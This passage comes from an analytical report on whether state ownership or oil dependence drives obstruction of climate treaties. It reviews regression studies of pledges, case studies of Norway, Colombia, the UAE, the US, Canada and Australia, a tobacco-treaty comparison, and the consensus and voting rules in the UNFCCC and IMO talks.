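A better comparison would apply the same definition of obstruction to every country, which requires a way to judge intent. *Climate Obstruction: A Global Assessment*, the 2025 book that includes De Pryck and colleagues' chapter, defines obstruction as intentional action to slow or oppose policies based on the best available science. Carlos Milani, one of its editors, told Mongabay India that researchers should compare what a government argues abroad with what it does at home. At COP21, India defended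 its right to higher emissions as a matter of justice for poor countries. The book questions that argument because it found no evidence that the Indian government put its own poor first.

The test is helpful but incomplete. A government can neglect its poor and still be right that rich countries caused most of the warming. It can also make an insincere argument to get a better deal, which is bargaining rather than obstruction.

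Saudi Arabia's explanation for declining to "welcome" a report at Katowice does less well on the same test. The negotiator Ayman Shasly told Carbon Brief that delegates to the climate talks should "stay away from the IPCC" and let it get on with its scientific work. That would be a respectable reason, but researchers recorded Saudi delegates intervening seven times during the panel's sixth assessment to add "unabated" to sentences about emission cuts.

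## Statistical comparisons of countries

The count of 45 Saudi acts of obstruction had no comparison country, whereas statistical studies compare dozens of countries. Most use regression to estimate how an outcome, such as the strength of a climate pledge, differs with oil income among countries with the same wealth, political system and other measured features. Many of these studies include oil income, but very few include state ownership.

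### Oil income and the strength of pledges

*The domestic politics of international climate commitments* (Tørstad, Sælen and Bøyum, 2019) examines the first round of national pledges (NDCs) under the Paris Agreement. It has scores for 170 countries, 149 of which had enough other data to be included in the main regression. Each country's score is the warming by 2100 that would follow if every country made an equally demanding pledge, measured by whichever of three fairness principles suits the scored country best. Scores ranged from 1.2°C, mostly for African countries, to more than 5.1°C for Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and South Africa.

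Countries with higher coal rents made weaker pledges. An extra 1 percent of GDP in coal rents corresponded to a pledge about 1°C worse, but coal rents averaged only 0.07 percent of GDP, so the result matters for few countries. Oil and gas rents had no clear effect.

A result like that can mean that oil makes no difference or that the data are too thin to tell. Each additional percent of GDP from oil rents was associated with a pledge 0.022°C stronger, with a standard error of 0.021. The 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from about 0.02°C weaker to 0.06°C stronger. For a country with oil rents of 30 percent of GDP, this implies a pledge between 0.6°C weaker and 1.9°C stronger than that of a similar country without oil. The data are consistent with a moderate harmful effect but not with a very large one.

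However, the regression holds wealth and democracy constant, and richer and less democratic countries made weaker pledges. Saudi Arabia is rich because of oil, and oil money may also help its rulers do without elections. If so, part of oil's influence shows up in the regression as an effect of wealth and autocracy. *When do oil autocracies formally commit to climate change mitigation?* (Michael 2025) summarises work by Tadadjeu and colleagues that found this kind of indirect effect. Dependence on oil rents was associated with less stringent climate policies, partly because it was associated with less democracy.

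Coal and oil should also differ, because a pledge normally covers emissions inside a country's own borders. Most of the world's coal is burned in the country that mines it, so a strict pledge threatens the mines directly. Saudi Arabia exports most of its oil, so a pledge to cut its domestic emissions would cost the treasury much less than a COP decision that persuaded China and India to buy less.

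Tørstad and colleagues repeated the test with two other scores. On an index from the environmental group Germanwatch, covering 53 countries, each extra percent of GDP in oil rents went with a score about 1.1 points lower. The result was significant only at the 10 percent level, meaning that a gap at least that large would occur by chance up to one time in ten if oil made no difference. On ratings from Climate Action Tracker, covering 28 countries, the oil effect was practically zero. Both scores also reflect what governments do to carry out their pledges, so they measure something slightly different from the first score.

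### The second round of pledges

Governments have since updated their pledges, and *The Power of Peers* (Van Coppenolle, 2025) applied much the same regression to both rounds. The table gives the estimated change in a pledge, in degrees, for each additional 1% of GDP in rents. Negative numbers mean weaker pledges.

| Pledges compared | Countries | Oil rents | Gas rents | Coal rents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
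| First round, Tørstad and colleagues | 149 | +0.022 | −0.068 | −0.963 (significant at 5%) |
| First round, Van Coppenolle | 155 | −0.003 | −0.003 | +0.008 |
| Updated pledges | 142 | −0.036 | +0.037 | −0.100 |
| Updated pledges, among countries with equal first pledges | 142 | −0.034 (significant at 10%) | +0.019 | −0.080 |

The coal effect disappeared, even for the first round. A few unusual countries may explain the difference. In Van Coppenolle's data, coal rents averaged 0.14 percent of GDP but reached 9.4 percent in one case, and a single country that far from the rest can shift the estimate.

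A weak oil effect appeared instead. Among countries with equally ambitious first pledges, one with oil rents of 20 percent of GDP would on average make an updated pledge about 0.7°C weaker than one without oil. Van Coppenolle then controlled for the average ambition of each country's peers, defining "peers" in seven ways. The oil estimate stayed negative in all seven versions, but in two it was no longer significant even at the 10 percent level. Van Coppenolle states that the study shows correlation, not causation.

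Van Coppenolle also reviewed seven earlier studies of what drives pledges. Only three tested a direct measure of fossil-fuel income or use, and none tested state ownership. One of the three is Tørstad and colleagues' paper, and another is a paper by Peterson, van Asselt and colleagues (2023) on updated pledges from 111 countries. In that paper, fossil-fuel rents did not help predict which countries strengthened their targets. Prior government consultation with civil society, business and labour groups did, according to the Wuppertal Institute's summary.

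The remaining study covered 32 countries and used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions rather than the separate effect of each. Three combinations led to weak pledges: a recession with heavy use of fossil fuels for energy, a recession with low human development, and heavy fossil-fuel use with high human development. Saudi Arabia, the United States and Singapore, which has almost no oil, all fit the third. In this sample, countries' use of fossil fuels mattered more than their sales, since the share of fossil fuels in GDP added nothing to the explanation.

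Taken together, the pledge studies give weak support at best to the idea that oil income makes for weaker pledges.

### Differences among oil autocracies

The link with oil income is clearer when researchers compare autocracies with one another. Michael studied 33 autocracies that exported oil or gas between 2005 and 2019 and counted the renewable-energy policies each adopted every year. On average, a country adopted a little over one policy every two years. Vietnam adopted 37 over the whole period, Kuwait six and Sudan none. In a Poisson regression, a method suited to counts of events, each additional percentage point of GDP from oil and gas rents was associated with about 2.7 percent fewer policies, so a country with rents 10 points higher would adopt about 24 percent fewer.

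The value of a country's oil and gas production per person had no clear effect once the regression included dependence. This supports the distinction between having a lot of oil and depending on it for income. It also fits a rough pattern among OPEC members up to 2004, in which those with other sources of income tended to be less obstructive.

The outcome is a generous measure of climate policy, though, because a minor subsidy counts as much as a national programme and the count doesn't show whether governments carried out their policies. Oil exporters also have a commercial reason to build solar plants, since they can export the oil they would otherwise burn in power stations. In the closed autocracies, which include Saudi Arabia, the negative effect held for oil and gas rents combined but disappeared when Michael tested oil and gas separately.

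Michael also found that countries more open to foreign investment adopted fewer renewable-energy policies, and that dependence on oil and gas seemed to hold back adoption more in those countries. Michael suggests that foreign oil companies press such governments to keep expanding production. If that is right, private foreign owners are a bigger obstacle than the state. But the finding about oil and gas dependence was significant only at the 10 percent level, and the index of openness covers investment rules for the whole economy, not who owns the oil fields.

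All these comparisons are limited because countries such as Vietnam and Sudan differ in many ways, and a regression can adjust only for the differences somebody has measured. A stricter method compares each country with itself over time, after removing changes that affected all countries. Between 1990 and 2021, in 108 countries under authoritarian rule, emissions rose by about half a tonne per person for every additional $1,000 of oil and gas income per person, or around 7 percent of average emissions in these countries.

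The increase was about 0.48 tonnes where legislatures and other bodies could hardly check the government, and 0.13 tonnes where they were relatively strong. One explanation is that hearings and investigations make it harder for a ruler to use oil money to stay in power, which lowers the political value of the oil. The people doing the checking need not care about the climate. In 2009, for example, Kuwaiti legislators got refinery contracts worth billions of dollars cancelled because they suspected misuse of public funds.

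Adjusting for whether a country had a national oil company left these results broadly unchanged. This is weak evidence that ownership doesn't matter, because comparing a country with itself cannot reveal the effect of something that never changes, and most large petrostates had founded their national oil companies well before 1990. The results therefore support an effect of oil income without showing whether ownership adds to it.

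### State ownership and environmental performance

In an article for LSE Business Review, Grosman, Musacchio and Schnyder directly compared state ownership with carbon dioxide emissions in 76 countries. They counted how many of each country's ten largest companies by revenue the government controlled, meaning that it held more than half of the votes, and measured emissions per dollar of GDP in 2020. Countries with more state-controlled companies tended to emit more per dollar of GDP, particularly among OPEC members and their partners, such as Russia and Kazakhstan.

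In countries that belong to Europe's emissions-trading system, by contrast, having more state-controlled companies was associated with lower emissions. The system caps total emissions from power plants and heavy industry and makes companies hold a tradable permit for each tonne. Grosman and colleagues conclude that state ownership can help the climate if the right rules accompany it.

That is plausible, but their data cannot establish it. The figures are simple correlations, with no adjustment for income, industry or climate. A country's ten largest companies may include banks and telephone operators, which burn little fuel whoever owns them. State-owned European power companies often run nuclear or hydroelectric plants, as EDF does in France, and those plants would have low emissions with or without a trading system. Grosman and colleagues also say that countries with high emissions per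 person often have extensive state ownership, but one of their examples is India, where emissions per person are well below the world average.

Hsu, Liang and Matos (2021), in *Leviathan Inc. and Corporate Environmental Engagement*, compared companies instead of countries and reached a more favourable view of state ownership. Their data covered listed companies in 44 countries from 2004 to 2017, and they classed a company as state-owned if a government held at least 25 percent. State-owned companies had better environmental ratings than others and emitted less carbon dioxide.

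The study tested in several ways whether state ownership was the cause of the better environmental ratings. One test looked at how companies responded to events that made environmental risks more obvious. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, state-owned companies improved their ratings, especially utilities and companies in countries with more nuclear power. They also improved after unusually hot weather and after the government moved to the left. Formerly state-owned companies still did better than others, which counts against the possibility that governments had merely kept the cleanest ones.

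Hsu and colleagues found the effect when a company's home government held the shares directly, but not when the owner was a foreign government or a sovereign wealth fund. They suggest that sovereign wealth funds focus more on financial returns. The Saudi PIF, which has stakes in both Aramco and the AI company Humain, is one of these funds.

Their findings apply less well to oil companies in petrostates. The ratings rank each company against others in its industry, so an oil producer can score well by leaking less methane than its competitors while selling as much oil as it can. The sample also leaves out unlisted companies, which included Aramco during those years.

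Both studies fit the view that state ownership gives a government more power to get what it already wants, whether that is cleaner companies or more oil sales, so they conflict less than they appear to. Hsu and colleagues found that state ownership had a stronger effect in countries with insecure energy supplies, whose governments benefit when companies use less fuel. The link Grosman and colleagues describe between state ownership and high emissions was strongest among oil exporters, whose governments benefit from selling more fuel.

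Neither study tested this. A suitable regression would look something like this:

ambition = a + b × rents + c × ownership + d × (rents × ownership)

Here c is the effect of state ownership in a country with no oil income, and d is how much that effect changes when rents rise by one percent of GDP. If ownership strengthens whatever interest a government already has, c should be zero or positive and d should be negative. None of the studies above estimates d.

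### Two obstacles to finding the cause

The main difficulty is that ownership and dependence usually occur together. Suppose the correlation between them across countries were 0.9, an invented but not absurd figure. Then 81 percent of the variation in ownership would be shared with dependence, and only the other 19 percent could help separate their effects. A sample of 149 countries would contain about as much information on the effect of ownership as a sample of 28 in which the two were unrelated. The margin of error would be 2.3 times as wide as it would be if they were unrelated in all 149.

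Data on more countries like Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, where the state both owns the oil industry and depends on its revenue, would not help much to separate the effects of ownership from those of dependence. Even the few countries with only one of the two can mislead, because governments choose what to own. A government that already intends to live off its oil has more reason to nationalise it, and ownership would then be correlated with obstruction of climate treaties without having caused it.

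Rents are also an imperfect measure of what a government stands to lose. Two countries with oil rents of 15 percent of GDP have the same value for rents in these regressions even if one government collects nearly all of the money and the other leaves half to private shareholders. An effect of rents could therefore come from the government's potential losses, from lobbying by private companies or from workers who fear for their jobs.

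The other obstacle is that pledges and emissions do not directly measure how a country negotiates. Emissions are the less direct of the two, since they also depend on the weather, the mix of industries and how much people drive. Van Coppenolle found that countries in the same negotiating groups did not move towards one another in their updated pledges, although countries in the same region did, which suggests a gap between pledges and diplomacy. Members of the Arab Group, for example, may take a common position at a COP and then submit quite different NDCs.

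### Negotiating positions as the outcome

A few researchers have studied the negotiations. Bailer and Weiler (2014), in *A political economy of positions in climate change negotiations*, used documents and interviews with negotiators to identify governments' opening positions for the 2009 Copenhagen summit on cutting emissions and on paying for cuts in poorer countries. A country's vulnerability to climate change, its power and whether it was a democracy were among the best predictors of its position. Democracies were more willing than other states to pay, but no more willing to commit to large cuts of their own, which Bailer and Weiler attribute to pressure from domestic industry.

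The study also included the size of each country's fossil-fuel industry, expecting larger industries to go with less cooperative positions. This variable does not distinguish between a national oil company and a private one of the same size. The study's definition of cooperation is also a problem for research on obstruction. It counts a position as more cooperative the closer it is to the median of all countries' positions, on the theory that moderate positions make compromise easier. By that standard, a small island state demanding very deep cuts could look as uncooperative as an oil exporter that wants none.

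Opening positions also don't show tactics, which make up most of the case against Saudi Arabia. An earlier study, *Strategy in the climate change negotiations* (Bailer, 2012), covers them more directly. Bailer interviewed 58 delegations that had been in Copenhagen and asked what determined whether they used "hard" strategies, which add conflict to a negotiation. Economically powerful states were more likely to use them. Controlling for economic status, democracies used them less, but lobbying by high-emitting companies or environmental groups could push them towards harder tactics.

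Lobbying is a poor measure of a national oil company's influence. ExxonMobil has to persuade a government from outside, whereas Saudi and Nigerian oil officials have sat on their countries' climate delegations. A researcher who measured pressure from domestic interest groups might find very little in Saudi Arabia, because the interest group is already part of the government.

Larger collections of positions exist. *States' interests at international climate negotiations* (Genovese 2014) records the positions of more than 90 countries in two periods, 2001 to 2004 and 2008 to 2011. It draws on official UNFCCC documents and governments' own reports, and combines coding by topic with automated text analysis. *National interests and coalition positions on climate change* (Castro 2020) uses automated analysis of written submissions to study what countries give up when they negotiate as a coalition.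 Joining a coalition adds to a country's bargaining power, but the shared position may differ from what the country wants. This makes it harder to score oil exporters individually, since a text from the Arab Group may reflect Saudi preferences much better than Lebanese or Somali ones.

None of these studies isolates the effect of state ownership on how governments negotiate. Researchers could combine Genovese's data on negotiating positions with data on who owns each country's oil industry, and compare countries with similar oil income. But very few countries depend heavily on oil and leave most of the industry in private hands, and those few would determine the result.

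## States with similar industries but different ownership

The ideal comparison for Saudi Arabia would be a country that depends on oil just as heavily but leaves the industry to private companies, and no country fits exactly. Papua New Guinea, where private companies run the gas exports, comes fairly close. In 2011 it supported a voting rule for the climate talks, but its gas exports began only in 2014, so the government had little of that income to protect at the time.

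Norway, Colombia and the United Arab Emirates own large oil companies but have not negotiated on climate the way Saudi Arabia does. The United States, Canada and Australia leave oil, gas and coal mostly to private companies, and all three have at some point refused or abandoned a climate treaty.

### Norway

As owner and tax collector, the Norwegian state bears most of any fall in oil profits, and petroleum supplies between a quarter and a third of its revenue in most years. Despite this financial interest in slowing the climate talks, Norway began taxing carbon dioxide from its offshore platforms in 1991, ratified the Kyoto Protocol and supported the fossil-fuel roadmap in Belém.

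At the climate summit in Antalya, Norway joined the EU and Britain in rejecting the final draft, while Russia and the Arab countries supported it. *Strid om fossil energi* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the Norwegian climate minister, Sigrun Aasland, told the closing session that the draft went backwards from earlier agreements. *Norway embarrassed at climate summit, but won't stop pumping oil* (Norway's News in English, 2026) counts Norway among the oil producers that contributed to the failure. Norway's refusal did contribute, but Norway refused the text because it was too weak.

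The criticism of Norway's record at home is stronger. Norway has promised to cut its emissions by at least 55 percent by 2030 but has so far cut them by 14.1 percent. Labour and Conservative governments alike have defended drilling further into the Arctic and refused to plan an end to production. In December 2026, however, the Labour government, which lacks a majority, agreed to widen a no-drilling zone in the Barents Sea to pass its budget, according to Euronews' *Norway expands Arctic drilling zone ban as part of budget compromise* (2026). Norway has also worked alongside Saudi Arabia, the United States and Japan to promote carbon capture in IPCC reports, as De Pryck and colleagues note.

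Norway thus supports limits on burning fuel but resists limits on producing it. Emissions accounting rules do not explain why it supports a climate treaty. Norway does not have to count the emissions from the oil it exports, but an effective treaty would still reduce demand for that oil.

Savings partly explain why Norway does not fight the climate talks. It puts its oil income into a wealth fund and aims to spend only about 3 percent of the fund's value each year, so a bad year for oil does not force cuts to pensions or schools. Yet Kuwait has saved even more relative to the size of its economy, and it has usually backed Saudi Arabia in the talks. The difference is that Kuwait still relies on oil for around nine-tenths of its budget, while Norway can pay for most of its spending from ordinary taxes. Norway also sells nearly all its gas to European countries that want strong climate agreements,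 so fighting the talks would mean opposing its customers and many of its own voters.

Britain drills in the same sea as Norway but sold its state oil company in the 1980s. The two countries took the same side in Antalya, but Britain's Labour government, unlike Norway's, has promised not to license exploration of new fields. Ownership may partly explain this difference, but Norway also has much more oil and gas left and collects far more tax from it.

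### Colombia under two presidents

The Colombian state owns about 88 percent of Ecopetrol, the national oil company. Coal and crude oil provided around 10 percent of government revenue and 35 percent of exports in 2023, according to *Colombia as a Leader in Climate and Energy Policy* (2026), a paper from SWP, a German foreign-policy institute. Gustavo Petro, who became president in 2022, stopped awarding new exploration contracts. Under Petro, Colombia became the largest fossil-fuel producer to support a proposed treaty against fossil fuels and helped lead the campaign for a roadmap in Belém. In April 2026 it hosted a conference in Santa Marta, organised with the Netherlands, where 57 countries discussed how to carry out the transition.

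Investors and rating agencies disliked Colombia's exploration ban, and SWP reports that the country's cost of capital rose just as it needed money to build up other industries. The ban also changed less in Colombia than Petro's reputation abroad suggested. It left 381 production contracts in force, and many of Petro's environmental measures were decrees that a successor could easily undo, as Dialogue Earth's *Colombia elections a litmus test for fossil fuel phaseout* pointed out.

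Abelardo de la Espriella narrowly won the presidential run-off in June 2026 and took office in August. He promised to expand exploration, permit fracking and rebuild Ecopetrol, according to ABC News' *Colombia's new president signals energy policy shift, backs oil and gas* (2026). He formally reopened oil exploration seven weeks later, at the swearing-in of Ecopetrol's new chief, according to MercoPress' *De la Espriella announces the reopening of oil exploration in Colombia* (2026).

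By mid-November Colombia had also left the Santa Marta coalition, and Ireland and Tuvalu were preparing to take over its leadership, according to AsiaOne's *Coalition to move away from fossil fuels presses ahead without Colombia* (2026). The coalition has continued its work, and 23 countries have announced national or regional roadmaps or plans to write them. Colombia has stopped leading but is not yet an obstructer, since leaving a voluntary coalition is much less obstructive than blocking a UN text.

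The state's shareholding stayed the same throughout, so it did not cause either change of course. Colombia's low dependence and its small reserves, enough for about seven years of oil, help explain why Petro could risk campaigning against fossil fuels. But de la Espriella concluded from the same reserves that the country should explore for more, so the election is the better explanation. Ownership let the new government change Ecopetrol's management quickly, but the exploration ban was a regulation that also applied to private companies, and Petro could have imposed it without any state ownership.

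### The oil executive who ran COP28

The emirate of Abu Dhabi owns all of the Abu Dhabi National Oil Company (ADNOC). Oil and gas supply roughly half the combined revenue of the UAE's federal and emirate governments. The UAE generally supported Saudi Arabia in the early climate talks, but in 2023 it held the presidency of the talks and appointed Sultan Al Jaber to the post. He was ADNOC's chief executive, a cabinet minister and the country's climate envoy, and he continued to run the company during his presidency.

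Critics feared that an oil company would now help choose the drafts and declare a consensus. Shortly before the conference, the Centre for Climate Reporting and the BBC published briefing notes that listed ADNOC's business proposals alongside climate topics for Al Jaber's meetings with foreign governments. Al Jaber denied using them. In a recorded discussion that November, he said there was "no science" showing that the world had to phase out fossil fuels to limit warming to 1.5°C.

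The outcome was better than many critics expected. During the conference, OPEC's secretary general urged member governments to reject any text that targeted fossil fuels rather than emissions. The UAE was an OPEC member, but its presidency got the parties to accept "transitioning away from fossil fuels". Al Jaber could talk to the Saudi energy minister as a fellow producer, which few conference presidents can do.

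As president, Al Jaber was easier on the oil companies on production. Fifty of them, more than half state-owned, signed a charter promising to cut emissions from their own operations. The charter did not cover emissions from burning the fuel they sell, which make up most of the emissions from oil. ADNOC continued to expand its capacity, and Al Jaber said after the conference that it would keep investing in oil.

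Hosting probably explains most of the difference from Saudi Arabia. A government loses more face by presiding over a failed conference than by objecting as a participant, so the UAE had an unusually strong reason not to obstruct the talks that year. Its economy is also more diversified, especially in Dubai, which depends mainly on trade, tourism and finance. Abu Dhabi's oil is cheap to produce, so ADNOC could expect to outlast its competitors in a shrinking market, but Saudi Aramco could expect the same.

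### Countries with private industries

Private companies produce virtually all the oil, gas and coal in the United States. Royalties and other charges on production from federal land and waters bring in less than 1 percent of federal revenue. Yet one research team cited by De Pryck and colleagues calls the United States "the nation most significantly undermining the call to action".

In the United States, the Kyoto Protocol met resistance in the Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds majority. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, senators voted 95 to 0 against any protocol that would set emissions limits for rich countries without new commitments from developing ones. Bill Clinton's government signed the protocol but never submitted it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The Global Climate Coalition, whose lobbyists had once passed notes to Saudi delegates,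 had some part in Bush's decision. A State Department official's talking points for a meeting with the coalition that June included the statement that Bush had rejected Kyoto partly because of the coalition's input.

Besides lobbying, another cause was the concern, shared by labour unions and many senators, that factories would move to countries without caps. Oil companies do not always get the policy they want. Rex Tillerson, who had just left the top job at ExxonMobil to become secretary of state, advised staying in the Paris Agreement, but Donald Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave. De Pryck and colleagues review research that attributes the decision mainly to domestic politics and Trump's own views.

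Canada can be compared before and after it sold its national oil company. The federal government founded Petro-Canada in 1975, began selling it in 1991 and still owned nearly a fifth of it when Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002. The government sold its last shares in 2004 and announced Canada's withdrawal from the protocol in 2011. If ownership had caused Canada's resistance to the treaty, the resistance should have weakened after the sale. Better explanations are the growth of Alberta's oil sands, the Conservative victory in the 2006 election and the fact that Canada was going to miss its target badly.

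Canadian governments have used ownership both for and against fossil fuels. After 2003, Ontario closed five publicly owned coal plants that had together supplied about a quarter of the province's electricity (Lorteau 2023, *For fossil-fuel reliant governments, climate action should start at home*). In 2018, Justin Trudeau's federal government, which supported the Paris Agreement, bought the Trans Mountain oil pipeline after its private owner threatened to abandon an expansion. In that case, the government supported the industry before it took a public stake.

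Australia's coal and gas are also mostly privately owned. John Howard's conservative government refused to ratify Kyoto, and Kevin Rudd's Labor government ratified it almost immediately after winning the 2007 election. Labor introduced a carbon price in 2012, and the conservatives repealed it in 2014. By 2026 Australia was running the climate negotiations in Antalya.

The table compares these countries with Saudi Arabia. The revenue shares are approximate, and the changes of direction are a rough count of how many times since 2000 a new government reversed the country's general approach to climate agreements.

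| Country | State's share of the main oil company | Fossil fuels' share of government revenue | Changes of direction | Best explanation other than ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 97.5% | 55% | 0 | Dependence on oil income |
| UAE | 100% | About half | 0 | Hosting COP28, diversification |
| Norway | 67% | 25 to 33%, mostly saved | 0 | Other taxes, European allies |
| Colombia | 88% | 10% | 2 | Elections, low dependence |
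| United States | None | Under 1% (federal royalties and charges) | 5 | Party politics, the Senate |
| Canada | None since 2004 | Small federally, about a quarter in Alberta | 2 | Elections, regional interests |
| Australia | None | A few percent | 3 | Elections, coal and gas lobbying |

Countries with private industries changed direction more often, but they are also all democracies whose main parties disagree about climate policy. Colombia owns its oil company and changed direction as often as Canada did. Norway is also a democracy, but its main parties agree on the treaties and the drilling. The absence of elections therefore explains the persistence of the Saudi position at least as much as state ownership of Aramco does.

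A policy can do lasting damage even if the next president can reverse it. The Senate's hostility to binding targets affected the design of the Paris Agreement, because Barack Obama's administration needed a deal it could join without a Senate vote. On the last day in Paris, American officials insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in a sentence about rich countries' emission targets. That wording has stayed, although the United States has since left the agreement, rejoined and left again.

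### State-owned cigarette companies

Tobacco is another harmful product that governments both sell and negotiate about. The World Health Organization's 2003 Framework Convention on Tobacco Control commits its members to measures such as advertising restrictions, health warnings and higher taxes. Hogg, Hill and Collin report in *State-ownership of tobacco industry* (2016) that state-owned companies account for more than 40 percent of world tobacco production. They ask whether state ownership is a "fundamental conflict of interest" or a "tremendous opportunity" for tobacco control, and use China and Thailand to show how differently it can work.

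| Country | State ownership | Tobacco's share of government revenue (approximate) | Conduct towards the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 100% of the national monopoly | 7% | Resisted strong rules, ratified in 2005 |
| Japan | A third of Japan Tobacco | Under 2% | Sought optional wording, ratified in 2004 |
| Thailand | 100% of the national producer | 2% | Supported strong rules, ratified in 2004 |
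| United States | None | Under 1% | Sought weaker rules, signed but never ratified |

The China National Tobacco Corporation and the agency that regulates it are in effect one organisation with two names. Its officials sat on China's delegation to the treaty talks. Many Chinese cigarette packs show famous landmarks, and at a 2008 meeting on health warnings, a Chinese delegate argued that adding pictures of diseased organs to the packs would insult the nation's culture. Chinese packs continued to carry only text warnings.

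The Japanese state holds a smaller stake, but its finance ministry both manages the shares and oversees the industry. Murphy and Crossley (2019) write in *Smoking cessation* that resistance to tobacco control in both countries typically takes the form of "shadowy dialogues between government officials".

China and Japan, which owned tobacco companies, weakened the tobacco treaty, but so did governments that owned none. The United States and Germany, where the industry is private, joined Japan in opposing a total ban on advertising. The final text requires a comprehensive ban only as far as a country's constitution allows. *Tobacco control and prevention efforts in Ethiopia* attributes the eleven years Ethiopia took to ratify the treaty partly to the government's ownership of the country's only cigarette maker. The United States still has not ratified it after more than twenty years.

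Thailand shows that a government that owns a tobacco company can still support a strong treaty. It banned cigarette advertising, fought a trade dispute with the United States over foreign brands around 1990 and later became the first in Asia to require plain packaging. Thai doctors and health campaigners had unusual influence, and some of the early rules hurt foreign competitors more than the state company. In Vietnam, where the state also owns most of the industry, *The development of Tobacco Harm Prevention Law in Vietnam* (Higashi, Khuong and colleagues, 2011) found that the ministries of health, industry and finance were the main players in the debate over a tobacco law. State ownership in such countries moves much of the dispute over tobacco rules inside the government, where the health ministry sometimes wins.

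Selling a state's stake in a tobacco company may not improve public health. The Examination's *The public-health dilemma of state-owned tobacco companies* (2025) reports that at least 17 countries own part of a tobacco company, and cites research showing that smoking boomed in several former Soviet countries after they privatised their monopolies without effective tobacco laws. A report described by FinChannel found no clear difference in health policies between countries with and without significant state ownership. A foundation supported by the cigarette maker Philip Morris International funded that report, so its finding needs independent confirmation.

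Tobacco gives somewhat better evidence of an ownership effect than oil does, because a treasury has less reason to oppose a tobacco treaty than a climate treaty. Whoever owns the factories, a government can raise cigarette taxes and collect more money while people smoke less, and it saves some of its own citizens' lives. Revenue alone therefore can't easily explain China's resistance. The monopoly's place in the government is a plausible explanation, along with the interests of tobacco-growing provinces such as Yunnan.

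Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty, which has no equivalent in the climate treaties, requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry's commercial interests. Guidelines from 2008 apply this to state-owned companies too. The rule is difficult to follow in China, where the people it is meant to keep out of policymaking also work for the regulator.

### What ownership adds

State ownership benefits an industry mainly by increasing its access to government. Saudi oil officials, Al Jaber and the managers of China's tobacco monopoly all represented their states in treaty talks. State companies also use this access at home. According to The Conversation, Mexico's Federal Electricity Commission and South Africa's Eskom have defended their monopolies against smaller competitors, sometimes at the expense of renewable power. American oil companies have also had plenty of access,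 but they had to work through senators, party donors and trade associations, and other interests could outbid them.

Access does not determine what a government wants. The UAE used the head of its national oil company to get a deal on fossil fuels that OPEC's secretary general opposed, and Thailand regulated its own cigarette company strictly. The United States obstructed both treaties without owning the companies involved. Among the states that own oil companies, Saudi Arabia differed most from the more cooperative ones in how much other income it had, although democracy and diplomatic ties also mattered.

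State ownership alone seems to do little to make an oil company's political influence last. A private company may have to rebuild its influence after an election, while a national oil company can keep its place in government for as long as the country's rulers support it. In Saudi Arabia that support has lasted throughout the climate talks, but in Colombia the oil industry lost it in 2022 and regained it in 2026.

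## The same interests under different decision rules

Saudi Arabia has done most of its obstructing in talks where a few objections can stop a decision. If this consensus rule explains its success, it should achieve less when a chair is willing to overrule objectors, and even less when other governments can outvote it.

### Objectors whom the chair overruled

At COP16 in Cancún in 2010, Bolivia protested that the Cancún Agreements did far too little to cut emissions. Patricia Espinosa, the Mexican foreign minister and conference president, adopted them anyway, telling the meeting that "one delegation does not have the right to veto", and the agreements stood.

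Two years later in Doha, the president was Abdullah bin Hamad Al-Attiyah, a former energy minister of Qatar. The parties were about to adopt the Doha Amendment, which gave the Kyoto Protocol its second period of emissions caps. The amendment also cancelled allowances that exceeded a country's recent emissions, which threatened surpluses that Ukraine and Belarus expected to keep. Russia, with their support, asked to speak. Depledge calls the request unmistakable, but Al-Attiyah ignored it and brought down the gavel.

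The three governments retaliated in Bonn in June 2013. They refused to let the Subsidiary Body for Implementation, which oversees how countries carry out the treaties, adopt its agenda unless it added an item on how the talks make decisions. The G77 and China asked the chair, Tomasz Chruszczow of Poland, to move on to substantive work. He ruled that the debate should continue, the G77 challenged the ruling, and he called for a show of hands. Depledge thinks many delegates probably did not know what to do, because so few had ever voted in the climate talks. A great many abstained, and the ruling stood. Russia got its item onto the agenda of the next COP, in Warsaw.

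Overruling Russia therefore changed the result in Doha but led to the loss of two weeks' work in Bonn. The amendment still needed ratification by three-quarters of Kyoto's parties, and it did not enter into force until 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. This delay did not depend on Russia, because most governments were slow to ratify.

Chairs have overruled oil exporters too, but mainly in the early years. At COP1 in 1995, as in 1992, the chair went ahead despite OPEC members' objections, and the parties agreed to negotiate what became the Kyoto Protocol. The objectors recorded reservations. Depledge's later examples of countries being overruled are Bolivia, Russia and Nicaragua, none of them a Gulf state. Saudi Arabia has usually objected alongside other countries, which makes it harder to overrule. It has sometimes given in when it was about to be the only objector,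 as it did over the IPCC footnotes.

### A vote at the shipping agency

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, prefers consensus but can vote. Amendments to MARPOL, its pollution treaty, need the support of two-thirds of the treaty parties that vote. They normally take effect automatically after at least 16 months, a procedure called tacit acceptance. States with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can still overturn the result by objecting in writing (The Maritime Executive, *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*, 2025). This rule gives extra weight to flag states such as Liberia, where many foreign owners register their ships.

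The IMO's net-zero framework would have been the first global carbon price on any industry. It set two targets for emissions from ships' fuel, one stricter than the other, both tightening between 2028 and 2035. Ships that missed either target would buy "remedial units", at a price that depended on which one they missed. The money would go into a fund to help developing countries clean up their shipping, among other things.

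In April 2025 the United States withdrew from the talks. In a diplomatic note quoted in *US exits critical global talks to decarbonize shipping sector*, it rejected "any and all efforts" to charge American ships for their emissions. The remaining governments approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters were among the 16. That many objectors would almost certainly have stopped the draft in the climate talks, so the voting rule made a large difference at this stage.

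After approving the framework, the governments met again that October to adopt it. A week before the meeting, the US State Department threatened to retaliate against any country that voted for it, including with tariffs and port charges, according to the Sabin Center's *State Department Blocks Global Carbon Tax from International Maritime Organization*. AFP's *UN regulator says shipping still wants to decarbonize* (2025) also describes intimidation and harassment by American negotiators.

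At the meeting, some governments proposed replacing tacit acceptance with explicit acceptance, so that the framework would take effect only after enough states had ratified it. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), written for the shipowners' association BIMCO, calls this dispute crucial. The draft contained fixed dates, some of which might have passed before the rules were in force. The meeting was close to voting on the question when Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year.

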